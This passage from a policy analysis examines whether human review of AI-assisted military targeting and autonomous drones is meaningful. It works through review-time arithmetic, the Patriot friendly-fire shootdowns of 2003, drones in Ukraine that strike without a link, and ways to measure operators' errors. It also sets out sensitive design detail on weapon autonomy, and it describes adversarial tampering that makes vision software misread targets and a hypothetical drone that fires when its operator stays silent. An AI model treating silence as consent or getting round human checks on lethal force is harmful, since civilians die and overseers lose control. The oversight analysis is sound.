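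Reviewing all 37,000 targets would take about 206 working hours at 20 seconds each, or about 6,170 hours at ten minutes each. Twenty reviewers working eight-hour days would finish the shorter review in less than a day and a half and the longer one in about 39 days. The Conversation cites an Israeli intelligence source who told Middle East Eye that having a human review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". That is hard to accept for a ten-minute review, because the war lasted far longer than 39 days. It may be true if analysts have to go back through hours of intercepted calls, or if the force can locate a person only briefly.

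The Israeli military replied that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the relevant definitions in international law. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on the law blog Opinio Juris, records that the military also rejects outright the claim that its AI tools are part of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people. The first reply describes a rule, while Abraham's sources describe what they did, so both can be accurate. The sources are anonymous, and six officers cannot establish how common the 20-second review was. But they were describing their own conduct, and they did so unflatteringly. One said that he "had zero value as a human" beyond stamping approvals, and that he did dozens a day. The military could settle much of the dispute by publishing how long officers had each file open, if its software recorded that.

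Vision of Humanity also describes a second stage, in which analysts passed anything they judged to be a target to a more senior intelligence officer. This second review helps only if the officer also examines the evidence, rather than approving the target on the analyst's judgment alone.

### Scarlet Dragon and 1,000 decisions an hour

The best-known American figures come from exercises. The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps began the Scarlet Dragon series in 2020 as a tabletop exercise. It now runs it three times a year with other services, government agencies and companies, according to the Department of War (the US defence department). Defense News' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* (2024) reports at least ten rounds of experiments by August of that year.

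Vision of Humanity reports that in these exercises, 20 soldiers using Maven handled a targeting workload that had occupied 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The next objective was 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, "or one every 3.6 seconds".

The 3.6 seconds is the average gap between one decision and the next for the whole team. People work in parallel, so each of them has longer than that. Twenty people have 72,000 working seconds in an hour between them, which comes to 72 seconds for each of 1,000 decisions. In general,

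reviewers needed at once = decisions per hour × minutes per review ÷ 60.

If we assume each review takes ten minutes, reviewing every decision would therefore require about 167 people working at once. Ten minutes is a short time to review a strike on a building with families in it.

Even 72 seconds is optimistic, because it assumes that all 20 people only approve targets. Some have to watch sensors or talk to the units that will fire. If only four of them have the authority to approve, each has 14.4 seconds per decision. If all 20 can approve but two people must examine every target, each examination can last only 36 seconds.

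A "tactical decision" may also be something much smaller than a strike. Defense News wrote of teams that might "probe" 1,000 targets an hour, and 72 seconds is more than enough time to redirect a camera. If 20 people now do the work that 2,000 did in 2003, the labour behind each target has fallen by 99 per cent. Much of the lost labour was probably clerical, such as copying coordinates from one system to another. But the published figures do not separate clerical work from the time people spent doubting a target, and they do not show how many wrong targets the 20 soldiers approved.

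### The pace in Iran

Stanley credits Maven and a related data platform with enabling US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets "in just weeks" during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. Stanley also credits them with cutting the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region from weeks to hours. Vision of Humanity gives the 13,000 figure as of 9 April, about 40 days into the campaign.

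The roughly 1,000 strikes on the first day averaged about 42 an hour. By the formula above, reviewing each for ten minutes takes seven people working at once, and reviewing each for an hour takes 42. Over the whole period, strikes averaged about 13 an hour, so two or three people could have given each a ten-minute review. On these numbers, a system with more than 50,000 users could have given these decisions a good deal of scrutiny, even at the pace that led Just Security to ask how much was realistic.

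The number of reviewers actually needed was higher, because targets arrive in bursts and a staff examines more nominations than the force attacks. If officers looked at five nominations for every strike, the first day would have needed 35 reviewers. But planners had probably prepared many of that day's targets well in advance. These estimates don't show how long anyone spent on a review, but the number of strikes alone would not justify a review of a few seconds.

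Admiral Cooper's remark about processes shrinking to seconds, which Stanley echoes, does not support the claim that the forces had reached 1,000 decisions an hour, although Vision of Humanity treats it as apparent confirmation. Chatham House reports that Cooper was describing tools that sift large amounts of data, and the time a process takes is not a measure of how many decisions a staff makes in an hour.

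It is unclear how much Anthropic's language model, Claude, contributed. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used Claude through Maven in the campaign. A source familiar with the department's use of the model told The Independent that it helps staff understand large volumes of intelligence reports faster, and that humans decide which targets to strike. Congress could not easily check this. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* describes lawmakers responsible for defence who did not know how the forces were using AI in the strikes. Rob Wittman, a member of the Armed Services Committee, was nonetheless confident that a human was in the loop.

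### What more time costs

A force that wants longer reviews can add staff, accept fewer nominations, or fully review only the riskiest cases. The table applies each option to the Scarlet Dragon objective.

| Arrangement | Decisions an hour | Time for each | Reviewers at once | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The objective, with 20 people | 1,000 | 72 seconds | 20 | Little chance of catching an error |
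| More staff | 1,000 | 10 minutes | 167 | About 500 trained people for cover day and night |
| Fewer nominations | 120 | 10 minutes | 20 | Most nominations go unexamined, so the force cannot attack them |
| Full review of the riskiest tenth | 1,000 | 10 minutes for 100, 30 seconds for 900 | 24 | Mistakes among the 900 pass easily |

Five hundred reviewers is not many for a large army, but they would have to understand the region, the effects of weapons and the law, which takes years of training. They would also need regular practice on the same cases, or whether a building was attacked would depend on who reviewed it. American policy has been moving away from such training. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports that the Trump administration sought to close the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress had ordered the department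 to create for training and doctrine on reducing civilian harm.

Accepting fewer nominations means leaving some lawful targets alone. Shereshevsky (2026) points out in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that the law never obliges a force to attack them. Armies have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they could not find and process every target. Shereshevsky argues, with the legal scholar Yuval Shany, that software removes this limit on finding and processing targets. A staff that once found a hundred lawful targets in a year might receive fifty in a day, and destruction could grow enormously even if every strike were lawful.

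One of their proposals is to limit software-assisted strikes that harm civilians to high-value targets, or to presume such strikes unlawful above a fixed level of civilian harm. Shereshevsky admits that "high value" is hard to define, and that the enemy might respond by moving more soldiers among civilians. It is also unclear whether an army in a bitter urban war would destroy less without the software.

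In Air & Space Forces Magazine, the retired US general David Deptula doubts that targeting procedures designed for counter-insurgency would be useful in a war with China, given its pace and scale. His objection is fair if reviewers spend an hour on each mobile launcher, but weaker if they spend ten minutes on a building. At ten minutes per target, a war with ten times as many strikes a day as the first day in Iran would need about 70 reviewers working at once.

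Reserving full review for risky cases requires far fewer staff than the other remedies, but it works only if the risky cases are identified correctly. If the program that misclassifies a school as a barracks also rates the risk of hitting it, the school will get only a 30-second review. The force should therefore sort cases by facts that do not depend on the classification. It could send all targets in inhabited areas, all individual people and all files with old evidence to full review. It should also fully review a random sample of the routine cases, so that the commander can estimate how many mistakes the quick review lets through. Sampling 5 per cent of the 900 would raise the number of reviewers from 24 to about 31.

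A bipartisan bill in Congress would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The requirement would last for five years after enactment and exempt missile defence. It addresses the quality of the check as well as the time spent on it. Verification would take drone flights and analysts' time, and because software already sorts or translates so much of the intelligence, lawyers would have to decide what counts as a non-AI source.

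### Pressure, rank and the screen

Developers seldom test a model with tired officers working under impatient superiors. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that developers' tests reveal little about how people use AI when they are stressed, short of time and working in a hierarchy. The tests also miss anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, and the gradual loss of skill.

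A heavy workload tires reviewers even when the time allotted for each file seems sufficient. A reviewer who has already approved forty well-supported files that day expects the next one to be well supported too. Some of the burden is emotional. One Israeli officer said that everybody there had lost people on 7 October, and that "the machine did it coldly, and that made it easier". A force can rotate reviewers and limit the number of files per shift, but both measures need more staff.

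Pressure to produce targets comes from senior commanders. In 2021 the commander of the Israeli intelligence unit 8200 published a book under a pen name, advocating a machine that could generate thousands of targets in wartime. AllSides' *‘Lavender’* (2024), which carries a passage of Abraham's investigation, quotes the book on a "human bottleneck" in both locating new targets and approving them. An army that regards approval as a bottleneck will try to speed it up. Stanley's testimony lists targets struck, users added and time saved, but gives no figure for nominations that officers refused or mistakes they caught. If those three measures are all a headquarters reports, a careful reviewer will just look slow. Counting corrections as part of the unit's output would take almost no extra effort.

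Rank makes it harder to refuse a target. A captain may doubt a target that a general wants approved, but the general can usually overrule the captain. According to Just Security, commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike on the school at Minab. Software can require anyone who overrides a warning to give a name and a reason, and can send both to a legal adviser outside the immediate chain of command. This will irritate senior officers and add seconds to decisions in an emergency.

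The screen's design can favour approval. If "approve" takes one click and "refuse" opens a form with six boxes, tired people will refuse less often. Designers can require the same short explanation for either choice and add a third button that sends the file back for more evidence. They can also reduce anchoring by showing the evidence first and the score only after the officer has entered a view. How strongly a machine's answer influences people in strike decisions is disputed, and Shereshevsky and two colleagues found no automation bias in their experiment. Still, asking officers for a first view takes fairly little staff time. If entering it takes 30 seconds, 1,000 decisions an hour would need about eight more reviewers.

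Loss of skill takes longer to appear. An officer who has only ever seen finished files may not notice that a file has no recent photograph, or that two of its reports come from the same informant. Officers need to keep building some target files by hand from raw intelligence. They will produce fewer targets on those days, but the unit will also have people who can work when the software is down.

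### The September 2026 testimony

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's notice of a House hearing that afternoon, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists speakers from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston.

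Human Rights Watch, which has campaigned for more than a decade against the loss of human control over the use of force, does not consider a human's formal approval enough. People who favour military AI make much the same point. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that armed forces should embrace the technology, but that a human in the loop creates "a false sense of security". If Abraham's sources are right, the 20-second review is a clear example, because it fails Singh's tests of comprehension and time even though the officer was formally free to say no.

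The two sides disagree about the remedy. Kahn argues that adding a person can make a system worse. For example, when a catapult launches an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier, the pilot's hands stay off the control stick because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably than even an elite pilot. But the Navy has seen many of these launches, and everyone agrees on what a good one looks like. There is no comparable record for deciding whether a particular workshop still repairs drones, or how many deaths destroying it would justify. The example supports letting software calculate blast effects, but it is weak support for letting software decide who or what the target is.

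For many targets, an approver can check the evidence without understanding how a system produced its output. The commander in the workshop case, for example, can look at recent footage of drones going in and out without knowing how the model arrived at its score. A researcher interviewed by Responsible Statecraft doubts that proper vetting is possible without that understanding. The doubt is justified when the score is the only evidence against someone, and the approver should then refuse.

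### Whether speed frees time for hard cases

Kahn's main reply to the critics is that AI can take over technical detail and leave people more time for larger choices, including whether an attack is lawful. Simple arithmetic suggests this is possible. Suppose that preparing a target file takes two hours, reviewing it takes ten minutes, and a team of 20 does both. The team completes about nine files an hour. If software cuts the preparation to ten minutes, the commander can have the team complete 60 files an hour with the same ten-minute review, or keep to nine and spend about two hours reviewing each. The commander can also choose 30 files an hour with half an hour's review, which is about three times the original output and three times the review time per file.

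Article 36 answers that, whatever the possible benefits, the pattern so far has been more attacks with scant human evaluation. The greater number of attacks is well documented. The evidence for scant evaluation consists mainly of anonymous testimony about one war, because no government has published figures on how its officers review targets. These records would show how a force used the time it saved:

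- Which parts of each file software drafted. When asked about strikes in Iraq in 2024 that reportedly used AI and killed civilians, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had played a part, according to Tech Policy Press.
- How many minutes reviewers spent on routine and on difficult cases, before and after the software arrived.
- How many nominations each reviewer handled in the busiest hour, since a daily average conceals the rush.
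- How often reviewers refused a target, asked for more evidence or changed the weapon.
- Which warnings somebody overrode, with the name and the reason.

If Kahn is right about a given force, the minutes spent on difficult cases and the number of decisions changed by a second look should both rise once the software is in use. If those minutes fall while strikes increase, the force has used the saved time for more attacks. An officer can inflate the minutes by leaving a file open, so the log should also show which images and reports the officer opened. Inspectors from outside the unit should hold the logs, since a headquarters under pressure to produce targets has a reason to alter them.

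## Engaging targets: limits set in advance, supervision and stopping an attack

After an officer approves a target and a crew releases a weapon, the weapon may find, follow or choose what it hits. The more of this it does by itself, the more human control depends on what people decided before launch: what the software was trained to recognise, where the weapon may go, how long it may search and what it does if no operator responds.

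Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* divides these decisions among three groups. Developers choose the training data, the software's structure and what the operator's screen shows. Commanders decide whether to use the weapon and within what limits. Operators guide it, watch it and end an engagement that is going wrong. In some ways operators have the least control of the three, although public debate tends to treat them as the main safeguard. Dividing the decisions this way applies Ekelhof's concept of distributed control to a single weapon.

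### From legal review to rules of engagement

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state to determine whether the law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. A review can reject a weapon that nobody can direct at a specific target, and approve others with conditions, such as use at sea but not in towns. Reviewers need evidence about the design, because unrepresentative training data can make a weapon misidentify the same kind of vehicle every time. If lawyers join the project only at the end, engineers will already have settled many of the legal questions.

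A legal review covers only the version of the weapon that was reviewed. If a later update enables the software to recognise a new class of target, the force in effect has a different weapon that has not been reviewed. According to Just Security, commanders are responsible for ensuring that substantially altered systems go back for review where necessary, but the unit that installs a retrained model may regard it as routine maintenance. A force could avoid arguments about what "substantially" means by repeating the tests after any change to the training data or the list of targets, and sending the results to its lawyers.

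Testing shows how often the weapon goes wrong if the conditions resemble those of war, including an enemy who tries to deceive the weapon. A 2026 paper by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, describes how researchers put pieces of tape on a stop sign and made vision software read it as a speed limit sign. Tests with unaltered signs would have missed this. They might also miss sabotage of the training data, because the software would be working as it was trained to.

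If testers see no wrong attack in *n* independent trials, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. Three hundred flawless trials are therefore compatible with one wrong attack in every hundred encounters. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 flawless trials. Few programmes can run that many outside a simulator, and a simulator includes only the surprises that somebody thought of.

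Training should teach crews when the weapon is likely to be wrong, not just how to carry out the procedure quickly. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on the Patriot air-defence system for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

Rules of engagement can forbid an attack that the weapon is able to make. But a rule that permits fire at anything the system classifies as hostile adds no protection against a wrong classification.

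### Limits on a particular attack

For each mission, the commander can then set the kinds of limit that the UN drafts called for.

| Limit | What it prevents | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Attacks on objects that nobody meant to include | A civilian vehicle or a decoy has the right shape |
| Area | Attacks in places that nobody has checked for civilians | The weapon's position is wrong, or people move into the area |
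| Duration | Attacks based on old information | The situation changes before the time runs out |
| Number of engagements | Repetition of the same mistake | The limit applies to each weapon, and the force launches many |

Where a weapon is used may matter most. In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, the legal scholar Lena Trabucco points out that most of the sea and many deserts and forests hold few or no civilians, so the same weapon poses much less risk to them there than in a city.

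Commanders should set the area and the duration together. Suppose staff have checked that an area is empty, and the nearest village is 4 kilometres from its edge. Villagers walking at 5 kilometres an hour would need 48 minutes to reach the area, but a car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour would need four minutes. If there is a road, a half-hour limit protects people on foot but not people in a car. The commander can shorten the mission, choose an area without a road or have someone monitor the road through a sensor.

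The edge of the area also needs a margin. If a drone without satellite navigation drifts by 2 per cent of the distance it flies, it may be 600 metres off course after 30 kilometres. A boundary 500 metres from a village might not keep it out.

Limiting the number of engagements is most useful when errors repeat. If software mistakes one model of tractor for a rocket launcher, and twelve of those tractors are working in the area, a group of drones might attack all twelve. With a limit of two, someone has to check the results of the first two attacks before the mission can continue. The limit has to cover the whole mission rather than each drone, because twelve drones that destroy themselves on impact can still hit twelve tractors with one attack each.

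The mission file records all these limits, so after a strike an investigator can compare them with what the commander knew at the time and ask, for example, why the time limit was two hours rather than twenty minutes. If the file contains only the manufacturer's default values, nobody chose the limits specifically for that attack.

### When nobody answers

Trabucco's article opens with a hypothetical strike in the near future. An AI-enabled Reaper drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote place and predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in 15 seconds. Operators receive an alert and a request to authorise a strike. The operator is still deliberating with three seconds left. When one second remains and the operator has neither approved nor refused the strike, the drone attacks, killing six noncombatants.

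Trabucco argues against asking only whether the operator had meaningful control. Developers designed the drone, and a campaign planner brought it into the area and authorised it to strike in remote places. One of them also decided, or failed to notice, that the drone would treat silence as consent. The operator may well have believed that the drone would wait for an answer, because a request for authorisation normally implies that nothing happens without it. An operator who believed this had good reason to take a few more seconds, and by doing so lost the chance to decide.

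Whether a system should fire when nobody answers depends on the harm that waiting would cause. Firing by default is reasonable for a ship's defensive system facing an incoming missile, because sailors die if it holds its fire. If a drone holds its fire over a vehicle on an empty road, the force loses an opportunity to strike but can often keep following the vehicle. The 15-second deadline in Trabucco's case was meant to allow a strike before the vehicle reached people's homes, but not striking would have protected those people at least as well.

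The default therefore trades civilian lives against a military advantage. A commander should choose it for each type of target, because an engineer who sets it once for every mission cannot know what would be lost by waiting. The orders should state the default, and the operator's screen should show it next to the countdown. The default can also be something between firing and giving up, such as tracking the vehicle and asking again, or passing the request to a second officer.

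The wording of the request can influence the operator's answer. Trabucco suggests that an operator may react differently to a 95 per cent probability that the target is an enemy than to a 5 per cent probability that it is not, though the two mean the same thing. Designers can show operators both figures and test whether the wording still affects their decisions.

### How many seconds an operator needs

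Suppose a drone is 20 seconds from impact when its camera picks up a child near the target. All the times below are invented.

| Step | Seconds it takes | Seconds left |
|---|---|---|
| The picture reaches the operator | 1 | 19 |
| The operator notices the child | 5 | 14 |
| The operator decides to stop the attack | 8 | 6 |
| The stop order reaches the drone | 2 | 4 |

The drone has four seconds in which to turn away. Now suppose the operator is supervising two drones, and a second alert appears at the same moment as the first. Even if the operator notices both at once, the second decision can start only when the first is finished. The second stop order arrives after 1 + 5 + 8 + 8 + 2 = 24 seconds, four seconds too late. For *n* alerts that arrive together,

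time needed = link delay + noticing + *n* × deciding + sending the order.

On these figures, an operator can supervise two drones only if each camera can recognise a child more than 24 seconds before impact, or about 670 metres away at 100 kilometres an hour. A force that wants one person to supervise ten drones needs either much longer warnings or a rule that the drones break off by themselves when several alerts coincide.

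Average decision times can mislead. If an operator has 12 seconds to decide and takes eight on average, but one decision in ten takes 15, the operator will fail to stop one attack in ten. Planners should therefore measure how long the slow decisions take, with tired people who have been watching an empty screen for hours. If the system logs when each alert appeared and when each order arrived, an investigator can make the same calculation after a strike.

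In Trabucco's case, the drone attacked 14 seconds after the prediction. An operator with the reaction times above would have needed 16 seconds to stop it, so supervision would have failed even without unusual hesitation.

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the rule and report the waiver to Congress, and defensive systems that cannot tolerate any delay would be exempt. The group says people need at least about three seconds to gain even minimal awareness of a situation, and gain little more after about seven. Part of its evidence is a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. The figures may be too low for targeting, because a driver who looks up sees a familiar kind of scene, while an operator may have to work out whether the people around a truck are soldiers.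 The group calls five seconds the lower limit of what is possible. A five-second legal minimum would rule out the worst designs, but it could also encourage manufacturers to treat five seconds as enough.

### The Patriot in 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado. The crew had about a minute to decide, almost four times the 16 seconds in the previous example.

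The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry into how a Patriot missile crew shot down a British Tornado. The crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming directly towards them. They queried it with their identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a signal that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but got no reply. They fired in what they took to be self-defence and hit the Tornado as it descended towards its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen instantly.

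Americans for Responsible Innovation says less than ten seconds passed between detection and impact. The inquiry's figure of about one minute to decide is more credible because its members had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries.

Most of the faults lay in decisions that people had made before that minute began:

- The programmed description of an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world. It was broad enough to fit a descending Tornado, and the inquiry thought it should have covered only the known threat from Iraq.
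- The rules of engagement allowed the battery to fire in self-defence on the strength of that classification.
- The crew had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised on generic threats and not on spotting false alarms.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and could not see the wider picture of aircraft in the area.
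- The battery had not loaded the codes for one of the two IFF modes in use. On the Tornado, the other mode had a fault, probably in its power supply, and no cockpit warning told the airmen.

The inquiry found that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed if the crew had waited. US Central Command's own investigation found no negligence and said the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). An operator can obey every instruction and still shoot down a friendly aircraft if the instructions rest on a classification that nobody has questioned.

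In its automatic mode, the Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before each launch. As Hawley recounts, they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone made the launchers ready.

Later in the campaign, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them to fire. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired a missile. Its seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile, and the pilot, Nathan White, was killed.

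The commanders had added a human step without making sure the person taking it knew what it did. The director thought "ready" meant preparation, but in the system it gave permission to fire. Separate commands for preparing and firing, or an on-screen warning that the next order would launch a missile, might have prevented the attack.

Operators could also have aborted the missile in flight. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because it found there had been enough evidence to abort. Hawley attributes that judgement to hindsight, since the crews had followed their Army training and believed they were shooting at a ballistic missile. The ability to abort helps only if operators have reason to doubt the target while there is still time to act. The military took more than 20 months to release its findings (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, Washington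 Post).

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reviewed the Patriot's overall record. The system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Eight engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. But friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The Board considered the largely automatic procedures suitable for heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to airspace with many friendly aircraft.

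By its figures, the roughly 60 deployed Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft more than two million times, so even an error rate of one in a million would be enough to produce two or three mistakes. By Hawley's count, two of the 11 Patriot engagements hit friendly aircraft.

Hawley traces the mismatch to the origins of the automatic mode. A contractor's engineer told him that its logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost nothing else flies. The Patriot works lower down, among airliners and friendly jets. Hawley had warned about relying on automation in air defence in a 1992 paper, and a member of the later investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

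Immediately after the second incident, the Air Force barred the Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved each engagement. Hawley notes that waiting for approval is often too slow against ballistic missiles, but Iraq fired no more of them. In Britain, the head of Strike Command recommended an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The ministry reported that work on the recommendations was under way.

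In the longer term, the US Army added more oversight to engagement decisions and included incidents like those of 2003 in its training, and crews learned to question the system's classifications. But as of 2017, Hawley found that the Army had not substantially lengthened training, that people still left the job before they became proficient, and that similar errors recurred in tests when events departed from the script. He does not oppose automation, and thinks that operators who intervene too much could be overwhelmed in a mass missile attack. His main doubt is about supervision itself, which an Army general described to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

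### Finishing the attack without a link

A Patriot operator can at least abort a missile in flight. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its operator, especially near the target, and both armies have responded by having drones fly more of the final approach on their own.

In the most common arrangement, a person still chooses the target. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026), a report in a Norwegian engineering magazine, describes drones that people fly by hand until a neural network recognises the object and steers the last stretch. An analyst with Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment told 24 Канал (*Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок*, 2026) that Ukrainian drones can complete an attack after losing contact with the operator. The American-made Bumblebee can pick out a particular target within a base, lock on to it and strike with or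 without a pilot, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), which cites soldiers of the Khartiia brigade.

How much control this leaves depends on the time between lock-on and impact. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone that locks on at 500 metres hits after 18 seconds, and an operator who has just looked at the tank knows nearly everything relevant about what will happen in that time. At 3 kilometres, the drone flies for 108 seconds, during which the tank can drive behind a house or the tracking software can switch to another vehicle. A maximum lock-on distance therefore limits this time, and commanders can set a shorter one near civilians.

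A drone that chooses its own target is a larger step. On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that operators had directed the drone to the station, but that it selected its own target on the final stretch, apparently with software trained to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a building and exploded before reaching the tanks.

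The evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and from experts who examined the wreckage. The drone had no antenna, and about six drones flew together without transmitting radio signals, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). This is good evidence that nobody could have called off the attack, but it does not by itself show that the drone chose a target, since a drone flying to fixed coordinates needs no antenna either. The stronger evidence that it chose a target is the code on its small Nvidia computer, which the experts say listed the kinds of object it was to attack. The Times reporters saw and photographed such computers in two other drones, but their article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

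On paper, this attack was limited to a narrow area and a specific type of target. Neither limit protected the people nearby, because limits on what a weapon may attack do not determine where it explodes when it misses. The limits also could not make up for the choice, made by people before launch, of a petrol station in a city, where civilians were likely to be present.

Ukraine has gone further at least once, if one account is right. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone engineer and entrepreneur, told New Scientist that in 2024 ten quadcopters flew towards Russian positions near Bakhmut with no link to any person. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, as quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* People later flew other drones to the area and found that the quadcopters had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. Smith, in *Fully Autonomous Killer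 Drones, update*, adds that the drones searched only inside a defined area. The test had a geographic limit but no video and, by Kokhanovskyy's description, hardly any limit on the type of target. The only public evidence for the test is the word of Kokhanovskyy, who has a drone company to promote.

Ukraine's defence ministry now prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target in the final stages, UNITED24 Media reports, though the country has no official framework for deploying autonomous weapons. Ukrainian forces are testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently, according to a former defence minister cited by Meduza.

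### What the military gains and what it loses

Without autonomy, a jammed drone is useless, and its crew may have to move closer to the enemy or call in artillery that endangers more people. Americans for Responsible Innovation regards this as the strongest military argument for autonomy. It adds that jamming also makes an error most dangerous, because nobody can see the error or recall the weapon.

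The argument is convincing for the last seconds of an attack on a target that a person has just seen, but weaker for drones that search for targets by themselves. A commander who cannot see what a drone attacks does not know whether it wasted its warhead on a decoy or hit friendly troops, and Valle considers full autonomy in Ukraine hardly desirable even from a military point of view. There are also other ways to counter jamming. Both armies fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which keeps the video feed and the ability to abort, though it adds some weight and somewhat reduces range.

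Where no link is possible, designers can build in conditions under which the weapon stops by itself. Each condition deals with only some of the changes that can happen after launch.

| Change after launch | Fixed boundary | Time limit | Breaking off when the target is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target drives out of the permitted area | Stops the attack if the drone's position is right | No help unless time runs out | No help while the drone can see the target |
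| Civilians enter the area | No help | Helps only if they arrive after it expires | No help |
| The lock moves to another vehicle | No help inside the area | No help | Helps only if the software detects the change |
| The soldiers surrender | No help | No help unless time runs out | No help |
| A ceasefire begins | No help | Stops attacks after it expires | No help |

Boundaries are least reliable where jamming also blocks satellite navigation. *Без GPS и постоянной связи* (2026), a report by the Ukrainian news agency УНН, says AI now helps drones and missiles navigate and correct their course in those conditions. The Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia carried stored pictures of the terrain for the same purpose. Testers need to measure the errors in such navigation before a commander relies on a boundary near a town.

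A weapon can still be dangerous after it stops an attack. It may explode above a street if it blows itself up when its time runs out, and it leaves an explosive on the ground if it only switches off. Some of the Russian drones failed to detonate and stayed largely intact, which left live munitions in a city and let Ukrainian experts read the unencrypted computer. A safer design would steer to a place planners chose in advance, disarm the warhead there and erase the software, but keep the record of the attack for investigators if the force can recover it.

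If a weapon keeps a radio link to its operator, its designers have to choose between a stop order and a permission that the operator renews, say every ten seconds. A weapon with a stop order continues its attack unless it receives the signal, so jamming can leave the operator unable to stop it. If the weapon needs renewed permission, it breaks off when the signals cease, and jamming ends the attack. Few armies at the front would accept a need for renewed permission throughout a flight, because the enemy could defeat all such weapons by jamming them.

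They could accept it for the search. A drone that lost its link before a person confirmed the target would turn back or disarm itself, while one that lost it after a confirmed lock-on at short range would finish the attack. This would keep most of autonomy's advantage against jamming, since the link usually fails close to the target. It would also require a person to see each target a few seconds before impact, which neither the drones near Bakhmut nor those in Zaporizhzhia allowed.

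## Whether operators rely on AI too much or too little

Having a person confirm each target protects civilians only if that person can tell a sound recommendation from a bad one. Suppose a force tests this in an exercise by having an officer review 200 recommendations from a targeting program, 20 of which are deliberately wrong.

| Recommendation | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 171 | 9 | 180 |
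| Wrong | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 185 | 15 | 200 |

The officer decided correctly in 177 cases (88.5 per cent), while approving everything unread would have been correct in 180 (90 per cent). By that measure, the force would do better without the officer. However, the officer stopped six wrongful attacks while blocking nine lawful ones, some of which the force could probably have carried out later.

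Accuracy is a misleading measure here because it counts a missed rocket launcher and a bombed family as one mistake each. If a wrongful attack is *w* times as bad as a missed target, the officer does better than automatic approval when 6*w* > 9, or *w* > 1.5, and most people would set *w* far higher than that.

### Separate measures for the two kinds of error

The approval rate is no better as a guide. This officer approved 185 recommendations, or 92.5 per cent. A second officer could reach the same rate by approving 165 correct recommendations and all 20 wrong ones, catching none of the errors. A third could reach it by approving 175 correct recommendations and 10 wrong ones, catching half of the errors.

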